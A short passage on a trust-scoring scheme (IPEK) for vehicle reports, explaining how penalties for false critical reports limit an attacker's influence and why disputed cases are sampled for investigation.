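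All three responses become less of a burden if repeated attacks reduce the attacker's influence. Under IPEK's rules, a vehicle must send 43 correct reports on trivial events for every false report on a critical one to keep its trust at 0.8. To apply such a penalty, the system has to determine which source was right, so it should investigate at least a sample of disputed cases, even when the safe action has already dealt with them.
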